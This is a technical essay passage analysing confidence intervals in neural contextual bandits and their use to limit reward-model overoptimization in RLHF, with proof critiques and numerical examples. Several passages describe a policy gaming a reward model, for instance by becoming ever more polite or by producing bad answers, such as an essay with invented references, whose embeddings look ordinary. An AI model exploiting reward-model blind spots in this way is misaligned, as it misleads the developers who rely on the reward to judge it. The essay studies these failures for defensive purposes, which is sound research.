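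The regret bound follows from the interval. If the true head lies in the ellipsoid, the best action's reward is at most its own upper end, which is at most the chosen action's upper end, which is at most the chosen action's reward plus twice its width. Each round therefore costs at most two widths. Each choice also adds xxᵀ to M and narrows later intervals. If no x is longer than G and λ is at least 1 and at least G², a lemma of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives

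$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top M_{t-1}^{-1}x_t \;\le\; 2d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TG^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the widths by b√T times the square root of the right-hand side. Since b is of order √d, the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

### NeuralUCB: the whole network as a linear model

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, replace the linear reward with a fully connected network f(x;θ), where θ contains all p weights. Let g(x;θ) be the gradient of the output, which records how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Close to the starting weights θ₀,

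$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + g(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Zhou and colleagues start the network with two mirrored halves that cancel, so f(x;θ₀) is zero. What remains is a linear model with g as its feature vector and θ − θ₀ as its head. NeuralUCB therefore chooses the action with the highest

$$f(x;\theta) + \gamma\sqrt{g^\top Z^{-1}g/m}, \qquad Z = \lambda I + \sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top/m ,$$

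where γ is the radius and m is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

The approximation improves as m grows. In a very large network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the gradients stay close to their starting values, and g(x)·g(x′)/m approaches a fixed number that depends only on the two inputs. This number is the neural tangent kernel. Its values for all pairs of the TK inputs that appear over the T rounds form a matrix Θ. If Θ is positive definite and m is large enough, some weights θ\* reproduce the true reward exactly at every one of those inputs: r(x) = g(x;θ₀)·(θ\* − θ₀). Zhou and colleagues therefore need to assume only that the reward is bounded. However, θ\* may be far from θ₀. The distance is at most √(2rᵀΘ⁻¹r)/√m, where r lists the rewards at all TK inputs. This bound is large when rewards differ sharply between inputs that are similar under the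 kernel, and it enters the radius as B did.

A direct use of the linear theory would give a regret proportional to p, which is far too large to be useful. Zhou and colleagues replace p with an effective dimension,

$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I+\Theta/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)},$$

and prove a regret of order d̃√T. If the inputs spread evenly over only r directions, d̃ is at most about r. If every input is unrelated to every other, with λ and all eigenvalues of Θ equal to 1, then d̃ is about 2,600 for four actions and 10,000 rounds. The bound d̃√T is then 260,000, although a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 10,000.

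Papers disagree about how often that happens. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020), which uses random sampling instead of an upper bound, shows that d̃ stays limited when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace of the kernel's feature space. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves that an adversary who fixes the inputs and rewards in advance can make NeuralUCB's regret bound grow at least linearly in T. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) discusses a closely related quantity, the information gain, whose best known upper bound grows like T^((d−1)/d) for inputs of dimension d. Multiplying by √T gives T^1.45 for d = 20, which guarantees nothing. Kassraie and Krause solved this problem with a variant of NeuralUCB whose bound is the square root of the product of T and the information gain, or about T^0.975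 in the same example, which is barely sublinear.

NeuralUCB's other difficulty is the size of Z, which has a row and a column for each of the network's p weights. Zhou and colleagues used 20 neurons and 420 weights in their synthetic tests, so Z was small. On real datasets, with 100 neurons, they kept only the diagonal of Z, which ignores every interaction between weights. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, Z would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, compared with about 17 million for a last-layer matrix with 4,096 features.

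In synthetic tests with three non-linear reward functions and 10,000 rounds, NeuralUCB had much lower regret than linear methods. It also beat a version that kept the gradient features fixed at θ₀, even though that version is closer to the linear model in the proof. The network evidently benefited from changes in its features that the theory treats as negligible. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that neural tangent kernel theory has limitations. Their proof also needs the network width m to be at least of order T⁷, or 10²⁸ for 10,000 rounds, though they think this requirement is probably far from tight.

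### Neural-LinUCB: an interval for the head alone

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, avoid the large matrix by exploring only in the last layer. NeuralLinear, an earlier method, did the same with posterior sampling, but without a regret guarantee. Write e(x;w) for the embedding that a body with weights w computes. Neural-LinUCB works as follows:

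1. Start with M = λI, a vector c = 0, a random head φ₀ and random body weights w₀.
2. In each round, compute the embedding of every action with the current body, and choose the action with the highest φ̂·e + b√(eᵀM⁻¹e).
3. Observe the reward s, add eeᵀ to M and s·e to c, and set φ̂ = M⁻¹c.
4. Every N rounds, retrain the body by gradient descent on the squared prediction errors of all past rounds, starting again from w₀.

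The head changes after every observation, while the body changes only occasionally. The algorithm does not recompute M after retraining, so M combines embeddings from successive versions of the body.

The radius is almost the same as for ridge regression:

$$b_t = R\sqrt{2\big[d\log(1+t\log(NK)/\lambda)+\log(1/\delta)\big]} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,B .$$

Theorem 4.4 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights,

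$$R_T \le C_1 b_T\sqrt{Td\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TG^2}{\lambda d}\Big)} + \frac{C_2\,\ell L^3 d^{5/2}\,T\sqrt{\log m\,\log\frac1\delta\,\log\frac{TK}{\delta}}\;E}{m^{1/6}} ,$$

where G limits the length of the embeddings, L is the number of hidden layers and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The left-hand term is the linear bandit's regret and grows like √T. The right-hand term comes from the imperfect embedding and grows in proportion to T unless the network grows too. It contains the error E = √((r − r̃)ᵀΘ⁻¹(r − r̃)), where r̃ lists the network's predictions during learning. If E stays bounded and m is at least T³, then T/m^(1/6) is at most √T, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the total regret is of order √T.

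The theorem has these assumptions, besides sub-Gaussian noise and a head φ\* no longer than B:

- Every input has length 1, and the second half of its entries repeats the first half. This is harmless, since one can stack any input on a copy of itself and rescale. Together with mirrored starting weights, it makes every embedding zero at the start.
- The embedding's gradient with respect to the body weights is smooth in the input. At w₀, the gradients for x and x′ differ by at most ℓ|x − x′|.
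- The neural tangent kernel matrix Θ is positive definite. Two identical inputs would give Θ two identical rows and an eigenvalue of zero, so the same input may not appear twice.
- The layers are large enough. Besides the T³ needed for the √T result, a supporting lemma requires m to exceed N¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ if the body retrains every 100 rounds.

The theorem also limits the training step size to order T^−5.5, divided by m and other factors. The body therefore stays very close to w₀, where all the embeddings are zero, so the theorem describes a network that hardly learns features.

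### Representation error

In a linear bandit, the reward is exactly φ\*·e. Lemma A.1 of Xu and colleagues replaces this with

$$r(x) = \phi^*\!\cdot e(x;w) + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \varepsilon(x) = \phi_0^\top\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial w}(x;w_0)\,(w^*-w_0),$$

where w is the current body and w\* is a set of weights within E/√m of w₀. The term ε(x) is the representation error, the part of the reward that the head cannot express with the current embedding. The lemma holds at all TK inputs, and its proof works for any choice of φ\*, because w\* absorbs whatever φ\* leaves unexplained. So φ\* is no longer a uniquely true head that more data would reveal.

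Substituting these rewards into the ridge solution gives the earlier error formula with one extra term:

$$\hat\phi-\phi^* = M^{-1}\Big(S-\lambda\phi^*+\sum_i \varepsilon_i e_i\Big).$$

Lemma A.4 subtracts the extra term before applying the usual bound, so that

$$\Big\|\hat\phi-\phi^*-M^{-1}\sum_i\varepsilon_i e_i\Big\|_M \le b .$$

The ellipsoid is still the right size, but it should be centred at φ̂ minus a shift that nobody can compute. The interval φ̂·e ± b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) omits both this shift and the new answer's ε(x).

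Neither omission shrinks reliably with more data. Suppose 10,000 training answers all have the one-dimensional embedding 1 and a true reward of 0.8. With λ = 1 and b = 4, the interval for another answer with embedding 1 is about 0.8 ± 0.04. If that answer differs in a way the embedding misses and its true reward is 0.5, the interval excludes the true reward, and more answers like the first 10,000 will only narrow the interval.

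Xu and colleagues argue that the error nearly cancels when they compare two actions in a very large network, but their argument has a gap. If Θ is positive definite, the gradients for two different inputs, divided by √m, stay at least a fixed distance apart however large m is. The undivided gradients must then differ by at least order √m, so ℓ must grow at least that fast. The theorem divides ℓ by only m^(1/6), so its right-hand term grows with m. The √T result treats ℓ as a constant, which the assumption that Θ is positive definite rules out.

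Lemma A.5, a supporting lemma, is also false as stated. It bounds the length of the shift M⁻¹Σεᵢeᵢ by 2Ud when every |εᵢ| is at most U. A counterexample has d = 1, λ = 1 and 100 rounds, each with embedding 0.1 and error U. Then M = 2 and the sum is 10U, so the shift is 5U, which exceeds the lemma's limit of 2U. The correct limit, U√(T/λ)/2, grows with the number of rounds T. This mistake looks repairable with larger layers or smaller training steps, but larger layers do not remove the problem with ℓ.

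### Each embedding must come before its noise

The proof of the ellipsoid allows an embedding to depend on anything from earlier rounds, but not on the noise in its own reward. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) states the same condition for a related inequality. Neural-LinUCB meets this condition because the network body that computes the embedding in round t has been trained only on earlier rounds, and the algorithm never changes that embedding once it is in M.

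Suppose 1,000 rewards have noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let λ = 1. If every embedding is 1, then M = 1,001 and the accumulated noise S is typically around 32 in magnitude, so S²/M is about 1, well below the theorem's 95% confidence bound of 12.9. Now suppose training changes each embedding to match the sign of its noise, +1 where the noise was positive and −1 where it was negative. The network has then fitted the noise perfectly, so S is 1,000 and S²/M is 999, but the overfitting can't be detected from M, which is still 1,001.

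Real training would rarely be so extreme, but any body that has trained on a label can adapt the embedding to that label's noise. Recomputing M with the newest body therefore breaks the condition, even though it makes the old and new embeddings comparable. The condition usually fails for reward models too, because developers compute all the training embeddings with the final body.

### What the experiments measured

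Xu and colleagues turned three classification datasets from the UCI repository into bandits, with one action for each class. They ran each algorithm for 15,000 rounds and averaged over ten shuffles of the data. Their networks had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and retrained every 100 rounds. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than LinUCB, NeuralLinear and NeuralUCB on all three datasets, and it ran faster than NeuralUCB:

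| Dataset | Attributes | Actions | Neural-LinUCB (seconds) | NeuralUCB (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 9 | 7 | 783 | 19,028 | 24 |
| Magic | 11 | 2 | 7,263 | 18,579 | 2.6 |
| Covertype | 54 | 7 | 3,443 | 11,941 | 3.5 |

The 24-fold gain on Statlog is exceptional. The regret comparison also favours Neural-LinUCB, because NeuralUCB ran with only the diagonal of its matrix; the full matrix required too much computation. Xu and colleagues name this approximation as one likely reason for NeuralUCB's worse results.

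These experiments support the algorithm more than the theorem. Each layer has only 2,000 neurons, while T³ is about 3 trillion. In the regret bound for Statlog, T/m^(1/6) is about 4,200 and is multiplied by L³d^(5/2), which is nearly 2,000. Unless the remaining factors are tiny, the bound far exceeds 15,000, the largest possible loss. The experiments also fixed the radius at 0.02, whereas the formula with R = 1/2, B = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 8 by the last round, roughly 400 times as much. An interval that narrow can still help a learner decide which action to try, but the theorem does not justify 95% confidence in it, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how often their intervals contained the true reward.

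Bui, Mallada and Liu (2024), in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, examine calibration, the match between stated and actual uncertainty. They warn that upper bounds from modern networks can be inaccurate, and they divide each observation's contribution to M by an upper limit on its noise variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 with expected value h, that limit is h(1 − h), which the algorithm estimates from the network's prediction. A reward with an expected value of 0.5 therefore counts for less than one with an expected value of 0.95. Their method was better calibrated and had lower regret than earlier neural bandits on synthetic data, UCI datasets and the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

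### Learning from comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two actions in each round and observes only which one wins. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, extend NeuralUCB to this case with the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, then pairs it with the action that has the highest upper bound relative to it. The matrix V is a sum over differences between gradients, like the difference covariance H with gradients in place of embeddings. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair of actions available in a round,

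$$\big|[r(x)-r(x')]-[f(x)-f(x')]\big| \le \nu\,\sigma(x,x') + 2\epsilon_m .$$

Here σ(x,x′) is proportional to the V⁻¹-norm of the gradient difference, ν is the radius, and ε_m is the error of the linear approximation, which shrinks as m grows. The bound covers only differences between rewards, as do the comparisons.

Like Xu and colleagues, Verma and colleagues assume unit-length inputs with repeated entries and a positive definite kernel matrix. They also assume that the sigmoid's slope never falls below some κ > 0 and that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Two rewards then differ by at most 2, so κ is at least 0.105 and the factor 1/κ in the radius is at most 9.5. For a reward model with larger gaps between answers, the factor would again grow exponentially with the gap. The effective dimension is also larger because it covers all pairs of actions.

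Their experiments used synthetic data, with five actions, five-dimensional inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The algorithm had lower regret than linear dueling bandits, but the tests departed from the theory. One reward function, 10(θ·x)², averages between 5 and 6 under their sampling, well above the assumed limit of 1. They also recomputed all past gradients with the current weights every round, so the analysis can no longer rely on each feature vector being fixed before its noise is drawn.

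Bae and Lee reduce how much a small slope increases the regret bound when the learner chooses one action and sees a yes-or-no outcome. They weight each term of the matrix by the slope at that observation, as the Bradley–Terry Hessian does, and prove a noise bound that depends on the effective dimension rather than p. The factor 1/κ in the regret bound becomes 1/√κ, which reduces a factor of 405 to about 20. A second algorithm estimates the slopes with the network and removes the worst-case factor from the leading term. Both algorithms still use the gradient of the whole network.

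*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) comes closest to a last-layer interval for reward models. Their matrix uses differences between last-layer embeddings, and after each retraining they hold the body fixed and refit the head. They report a speed-up of about 28 times over methods that use the full gradient. When the data are comparisons, the head has no formula like φ̂ = M⁻¹c, so the proof first shows that the head's length grows no faster than √t, then uses that limit to show that it stays bounded. Representation error remains, and the proof relies on the same smoothness assumption as Xu and colleagues' theorem.

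Oh and colleagues also divide each comparison's contribution by its estimated variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first action wins. This reverses the weighting in the Bradley–Terry Hessian, so a comparison with a 98% favourite counts about 13 times as much as an even one instead of one-thirteenth as much. The interval remains valid in their proof because the radius includes 1/κ, but its width no longer reflects how much information each comparison provides about the size of a reward gap. The weighting helped most when outcomes had almost no noise. On a version of Statlog in which the better class always won, regret after 200 rounds was 0.017 with the weighting and 0.199 without it.

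Oh and colleagues compare the layer sizes that the various proofs require. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements for 10,000 rounds are:

| Method | Feedback | Matrix built from | Neurons per layer in theory | Neurons per layer in main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Scores | All weights | T⁷ = 10²⁸ | 20 to 100 |
| Neural-LinUCB | Scores | Last layer | T³ = 10¹² | 2,000 |
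| Verma and colleagues | Comparisons | All weights | T¹⁴ = 10⁵⁶ | 50 |
| Oh and colleagues | Comparisons | Last layer | T⁶ = 10²⁴ | 100 |

Oh and colleagues also tried layers of 500 and 1,000 neurons, and the average regret per round still fell over 10,000 rounds. The algorithms evidently work with far smaller networks than the proofs require, so these proofs cannot explain their success.

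## The bound for reward models, and whether its assumptions hold

*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., NeurIPS 2024 version) applies the last-layer interval from bandits to reward models. Its theorem covers an infinitely wide network, but even in that case the proof wrongly treats every training answer as if someone had scored it separately, when people only compared answers in pairs. The interval may still help identify unusual answers, but the proof does not support its width or any stated confidence level.

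### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)} + \text{const},$$

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i^+e_i^{+\top}+e_i^-e_i^{-\top}\big).$$

Here r\* is the true reward, r̂ is the reward model's score, and e⁺ᵢ and e⁻ᵢ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison i. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for b, but say it depends on the data and on δ.

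The proof needs an ellipsoid around φ̂ that contains φ\*. Let pᵢ(φ) = σ(φ·Δᵢ) be the probability that head φ gives to the preferred answer in comparison i, which leaves 1 − pᵢ(φ) for the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues multiply each embedding by the difference between the probabilities that φ̂ and φ\* give to that answer, and add up the results:

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big([p_i(\hat\phi)-p_i(\phi^*)]\,e_i^+ + [p_i(\phi^*)-p_i(\hat\phi)]\,e_i^-\Big).$$

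Because φ̂ minimises the loss, G equals the accumulated noise in the labels. They then take an inequality from the work of Li and colleagues on generalised linear bandits:

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|_M^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\,\|G\|_{M^{-1}}^2 ,$$

where κ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid near φ\*. A lemma from the same paper limits the noise on the right, and the result is ‖φ̂ − φ\*‖_M ≤ b.

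To turn the ellipsoid into an interval, Zhang and colleagues use the representation lemma of Xu and colleagues, which writes the true reward as φ\*·e(x,y) + ε(x,y). They bound the representation error ε by a constant and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the rest. In practice they drop the constant and use the width alone to measure uncertainty.

The calculation takes little compute. A developer passes every training answer through the finished reward model once, adds up the outer products and inverts M. With 4,096 features, M⁻¹ takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Each new answer then needs on the order of d² operations, or about 34 million, compared with roughly 7 trillion to pass a 500-token answer through a model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining the reward model changes the embeddings, so the developer has to compute M again.

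### Single embeddings and paired comparisons

The inequality from Li and colleagues holds when each label depends on a single feature vector xᵢ. The difference between two heads' predictions is then a slope of at least κ multiplied by xᵢ·(φ̂ − φ\*), so adding up the terms produces the matrix Σxᵢxᵢᵀ. A comparison depends on two embeddings. The two brackets in G are equal and opposite, so the sum reduces to

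$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{n}[p_i(\hat\phi)-p_i(\phi^*)]\,\Delta_i=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top\Big)(\hat\phi-\phi^*),$$

where sᵢ is a slope of the sigmoid between the two predictions. The argument therefore supports a bound in terms of differences between embeddings, as in H, but not in terms of M.

Suppose a reward model has two features and 100 training pairs, and the two answers in each pair have embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The first feature, which has the same value for every answer, might be a polite tone. With λ = 1, M = diag(201, 3), while the unweighted difference covariance is H = diag(1, 5).

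| Embedding or difference | Width from M | Width from H |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.07b | 1.00b |
| (0, 1) | 0.58b | 0.45b |
| (0, 0.2), the two answers in a pair | 0.12b | 0.09b |
| (2, 0), a much politer answer against a normal one | 0.14b | 2.00b |

The comparisons give no information about the weight on politeness, because the two answers in each pair were equally polite. Under M, this weight is nevertheless the better known of the two. If φ̂ and φ\* differ by t in this weight and agree in the other, they predict the same probabilities for all 100 pairs, so G is zero. The inequality then requires 201t² ≤ 0, which holds only if t is zero. With H, the only remaining error is λt², which is covered by the usual allowance for the penalty, √λ·B.

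More data make this worse. With 10,000 such pairs, the width from M for (1, 0) falls to 0.007b, while the width from H stays at 1.00b. The width from M is at most √2 times the width from H, because ΔΔᵀ never exceeds 2(e⁺e⁺ᵀ + e⁻e⁻ᵀ) in any direction, but it can be smaller by any factor.

A shared feature is harmless while every answer has the same amount of it, but it can cause harm once policy training changes that amount. In this example, the Bradley–Terry loss has no gradient for the politeness weight, so without a penalty on the weights, the politeness weight stays at its random starting value. If that value is positive, the policy can raise its score by becoming more and more polite, and the intervals computed from M will be narrow for the resulting answers.

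Using M also breaks a condition of the noise lemma. Li and colleagues assume that each label's noise has mean zero given all earlier labels. If one comparison counts as two labels, the winner's label determines the loser's. Counting each comparison once, through Δ, removes this problem.

Replacing M with H adds almost no computation, since both use the same embeddings. The linear-head method in *RewardUQ* builds its matrix from differences, without the Bradley–Terry weights, but it then computes a width for each answer separately and adds the two widths to bound a preference. For a pair in the example, this gives 2.0b, whereas the width of the difference is 0.09b. The difference covariance is therefore most informative when the developer also applies it to a difference, such as a new answer minus a reference answer to the same prompt.

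### The constant is not the same for every answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that the constant in the theorem can be left out when comparing answers because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit on the representation error ε(x,y), which depends on the answer. Suppose answer A has a width of 0.1 and a representation error of 0.9, while answer B has a width of 0.3 and no representation error. Both satisfy the theorem with a constant of 1. A has the narrower interval, but its score could be wrong by 1.0, while B's could be wrong by at most 0.3.

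The limit on ε does not shrink as the network gets wider. The error is a product of the starting head φ₀, the gradient of the embedding at the starting weights w₀, and the distance from w₀ to the weights w\* that complete the true reward. The lemmas of Xu and colleagues limit the gradient to C√(dLm), where L is the number of hidden layers and m their width, and limit the distance to E/√m. The width cancels:

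$$|\varepsilon(x,y)| \;\le\; |\phi_0|\cdot C\sqrt{dLm}\cdot\frac{E}{\sqrt m} \;=\; C\,|\phi_0|\,\sqrt{dL}\;E .$$

Zhang and colleagues say that the gradient stays bounded in an infinitely wide network if the weights are scaled differently. This is true, but with this scaling the distance from w₀ to w\* no longer shrinks, so the product of the gradient and this distance is unchanged. Xu and colleagues get a term that shrinks with m only by comparing two actions and adding a smoothness assumption that conflicts with a positive definite kernel matrix.

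E also grows with the number of answers the lemma has to cover, because it combines the network's prediction errors over a fixed list of inputs. If all the answers were unrelated, so that the kernel matrix was the identity, and each of 300,000 training answers had an error of 0.5, E would be about 274. For the theorem to apply during policy training, the list would also have to include every answer the policy might write.

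Actual reward models do not meet the lemmas' other conditions either. The limit on the gradient assumes starting weights drawn from a Gaussian, but a reward model starts from a trained language model. Xu and colleagues' proof also keeps the embedding size d fixed while the width m of the preceding layers grows. In a standard transformer, the final embedding has the same dimension as the vectors passed between layers, so an infinitely wide transformer would have an infinite d, and the radius b grows with d.

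The proof also uses two inconsistent models of the choices. To build the ellipsoid, Zhang and colleagues treat σ(φ\*·Δ) as the true chance of each choice. But when they construct the interval, they add ε to the true reward, which changes that chance to σ(φ\*·Δ + ε⁺ − ε⁻), where ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the errors for the two answers. These errors bias φ̂ away from φ\*, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias. Xu and colleagues account for the corresponding bias in their bandit by shifting the centre of the ellipsoid, but Zhang and colleagues' proof does not include such a shift.

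### Using the same labels twice

The ellipsoid requires each embedding to be fixed before the noise in its label arises. Zhang and colleagues' proof treats the embeddings as fixed, but they train the whole reward model for up to three epochs, so the body may have learned from each label three times before it produces the embeddings for M.

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, so every choice is a coin toss, and one feature differs by one unit within each pair. If the features are fixed, the winner has the higher value about half the time, and the fitted weight is close to its true value of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Now suppose the body has memorised the choices and gives every winner the higher value. With λ = 1, the score equation becomes 1,000[1 − σ(φ̂)] = φ̂, whose solution is about 5.2. The reward model would then give each winner a 99.5% chance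 of being chosen, although the choices were random. H is 1,001 in both cases, so the width is 0.03b, and b would have to be at least 166 for the interval in the second case to include the true weight.

Training rarely goes that far. Zhang and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, and memorising random labels would raise that loss. This limits memorisation but does not restore the independence that the proof needs.

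A developer can split the data, training the body on one set of comparisons, then freezing it and using another set to fit the head and compute H. The noise in the second set cannot have affected the embeddings, so the fixed-feature proof applies to the frozen body, apart from representation error. With an even split, intervals in well-covered directions are about 1.4 times as wide as with all the data, and the body has less data to learn from.

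Developers could instead use the comparisons they already hold back for validation. Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations with an AI assistant has about 170,000 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues reserve 10% of them for validation. Those 17,000 comparisons affect the body only through the choice of checkpoint, and a developer can account for that choice by dividing δ among the few candidate checkpoints. Intervals from this set would be about three times as wide as those from the 153,000 training comparisons. A head with 4,096 weights would also have only about four labels per weight, so it would need a strong penalty.

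Statisticians often avoid wasting data by training two models, each on half of the data, and using the other half to measure each model's uncertainty. That works less well here because each model's body learns its own features, so the developer can't add the two matrices together and has to run both reward models during policy training. This adds computation, and needing little computation was the main reason for preferring this method to an ensemble.

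A developer can also take the body from a reward model that someone else trained on different data. *RewardUQ* does this with the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It freezes the body and trains new heads on other datasets. *RewardUQ* uses this design to compare methods, but the design also keeps the features independent of the new labels, as long as the new datasets share no labels with the Skywork training data.

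### Whether fine-tuning leaves the features in place

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of infinite width by citing earlier work on language models. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether the neural tangent kernel describes how pretrained models behave during fine-tuning. They extended the theory to Adam, a common training algorithm, and derived conditions under which it may apply to pretrained networks. In experiments on 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when they framed the tasks as filling in a missing word.

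This supports the idea that a pretrained network can behave almost linearly during fine-tuning, even though its weights are no longer random. But developers replace a reward model's output layer with a new head that produces a single number rather than filling in a missing word. The amount of training data differs too. Malladi and colleagues set out to explain why a model with over 100 million parameters does not overfit a few dozen examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues' reward model for the HH dataset learned from about 153,000 comparisons.

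Even if the kernel described reward models perfectly, it would not justify an interval from the last layer alone. For small changes in the weights, the change in the reward is approximately

$$\underbrace{e(x,y;w_0)\cdot(\phi-\phi_0)}_{\text{head}}\;+\;\underbrace{\phi_0^\top\frac{\partial e}{\partial w}(x,y;w_0)\,(w-w_0)}_{\text{body}} .$$

The last-layer interval measures uncertainty about the head but omits uncertainty about the body, whose billions of weights the preference data also determine imperfectly. If training barely moves the features, the network is approximately linear in its weights, and an interval covering both parts would need the gradient of the whole network, as in NeuralUCB. If training moves the features substantially, the linear approximation and the representation lemma both fail, so the theorem has a problem in either case.

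Later evidence suggests that training changes the embeddings in ways that matter. In *RewardUQ*, methods that kept the body frozen did worse than methods that trained it when both started from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models. The frozen methods improved significantly when they started from the Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models trained further on preferences. That training must have changed the embeddings enough to make a linear head more useful. The evidence is indirect, because *RewardUQ* did not measure how far the embeddings moved, and its score combines accuracy with confidence. The finding agrees with the earlier bandit experiments, in which NeuralUCB beat a version of itself with fixed gradient features.

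Because training on the comparisons changes the features, developers face a trade-off. Frozen features from a general language model satisfy the proof's independence condition but may represent human preferences poorly. Features trained on the comparisons represent preferences better but depend on the noise in the labels. Features trained on other preference data avoid much of this trade-off if those data are similar enough to the comparisons.

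### Unfamiliar answers with familiar embeddings

The interval depends on an answer only through its embedding. If a strange answer and an ordinary one have the same embedding, they get the same score and the same interval width, whatever the matrix or radius. Training can cause this problem by mapping different inputs to nearly the same features, which researchers call feature collapse.

Reward training can encourage collapse because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores in each pair, so preserving other differences between answers does not lower the loss. In an extreme case, the body might map every preferred answer to (1, 1) and every rejected answer to (1, −1). After 1,000 comparisons with λ = 1, M is diag(2001, 2001), and both embeddings have a width of 0.03b. If the body also maps an essay with invented references to (1, 1), because it has the confident style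 of many preferred answers, the essay gets the highest score with the same narrow interval. Using H does not help, since the difference between the embeddings of the essay and a good answer is zero.

Policy training can make such cases more common. The ellipsoid covers all embeddings at once, so it protects against a search through embeddings, but not against a search among answers that share one. A penalty on width discourages answers with unusual embeddings but not bad answers that have ordinary embeddings, so these bad answers become a more attractive way to raise the score.

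Besides the breadth of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues give other reasons to expect good features. They cite experiments in which researchers froze a network and retrained only its last layer on data without a misleading correlation, which made the network much more robust. The features already contained the useful information, but the old head had used it badly. They also cite work on language models fine-tuned on noisy labels from a weaker model. A head fitted to correct labels still performed well on the resulting embeddings.

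These results support looking for errors in the head, but they do not show that the embedding records everything that could make an answer bad. The interval depends on such a complete record when a policy is searching for high scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates. These layers may keep differences that the last layer discards, but they probably also keep harmless differences in wording, which would widen the interval for good answers.

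### The proven radius and the tuned radius

Suppose the features were fixed, the true reward were exactly linear, and the developer used H. The radius formula of Li and colleagues would then apply, with R = 1/2 for a yes-or-no label. For d = 4,096, n = 150,000 and δ = 0.05, b is about 47/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid:

| Largest reward difference | κ | b | b² |
|---|---|---|---|
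| 0 | 0.25 | 188 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 447 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 2,700 | 7 million |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 19,000 | 360 million |

The top row is unrealistically favourable because it allows no differences in reward. Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching how policy training behaves, so their b lies between 1 and 3.9. The smallest proven radius is about 49 times their largest b.

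They describe the choice of b as a choice of δ, with a smaller b corresponding to less confidence. The formula does not allow that interpretation, because it gives b = 188 even with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing. Nearly all of the radius comes from the number of features, d. Real embeddings may vary mainly in a few directions, which would reduce the effective d, but the formula still gives 40 with 100 features and 6.1 with one.

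The formula is a worst-case bound and could be far too cautious. Classical large-sample theory gives a more realistic figure. If every comparison is between evenly matched answers, the distance ‖φ̂ − φ\*‖_H is close to 2√d, or 128. The true head is then about 33 times as far from φ̂ as the edge of the largest tuned ellipsoid. With 100 features the distance would be about 20, still five times as far as the edge. The tuned ellipsoid almost certainly doesn't contain φ\*, so it cannot provide the protection against a policy's search that comes from covering every answer at once.

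The tuned values look more sensible for a single difference that someone picks without looking at the labels. Under the same favourable conditions, and leaving out λ, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is 2√(vᵀH⁻¹v), where v is the difference between the two embeddings. The interval then contains the true difference with these probabilities:

| b² | b | Half-length in standard deviations | Coverage |
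|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.12 | 74% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.58 | 89% |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.94 | 95% |

The upper end of the range therefore happens to match an ordinary 95% interval, but this depends on the two answers in each comparison being equally likely to win. If the better answer always had a 98% chance of winning, the coverage for b² = 15 would drop to about 41%. Using M in place of H could lower coverage much further in directions that paired answers share.

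The proven radius would also make the interval too wide to use, as in the earlier ridge-regression example. If 150,000 differences of length 1 are spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the interval for a new difference of length 1 is about ±31 points with the proven radius, b = 188, and about ±0.6 points with b = 3.9.

### The interval as a heuristic

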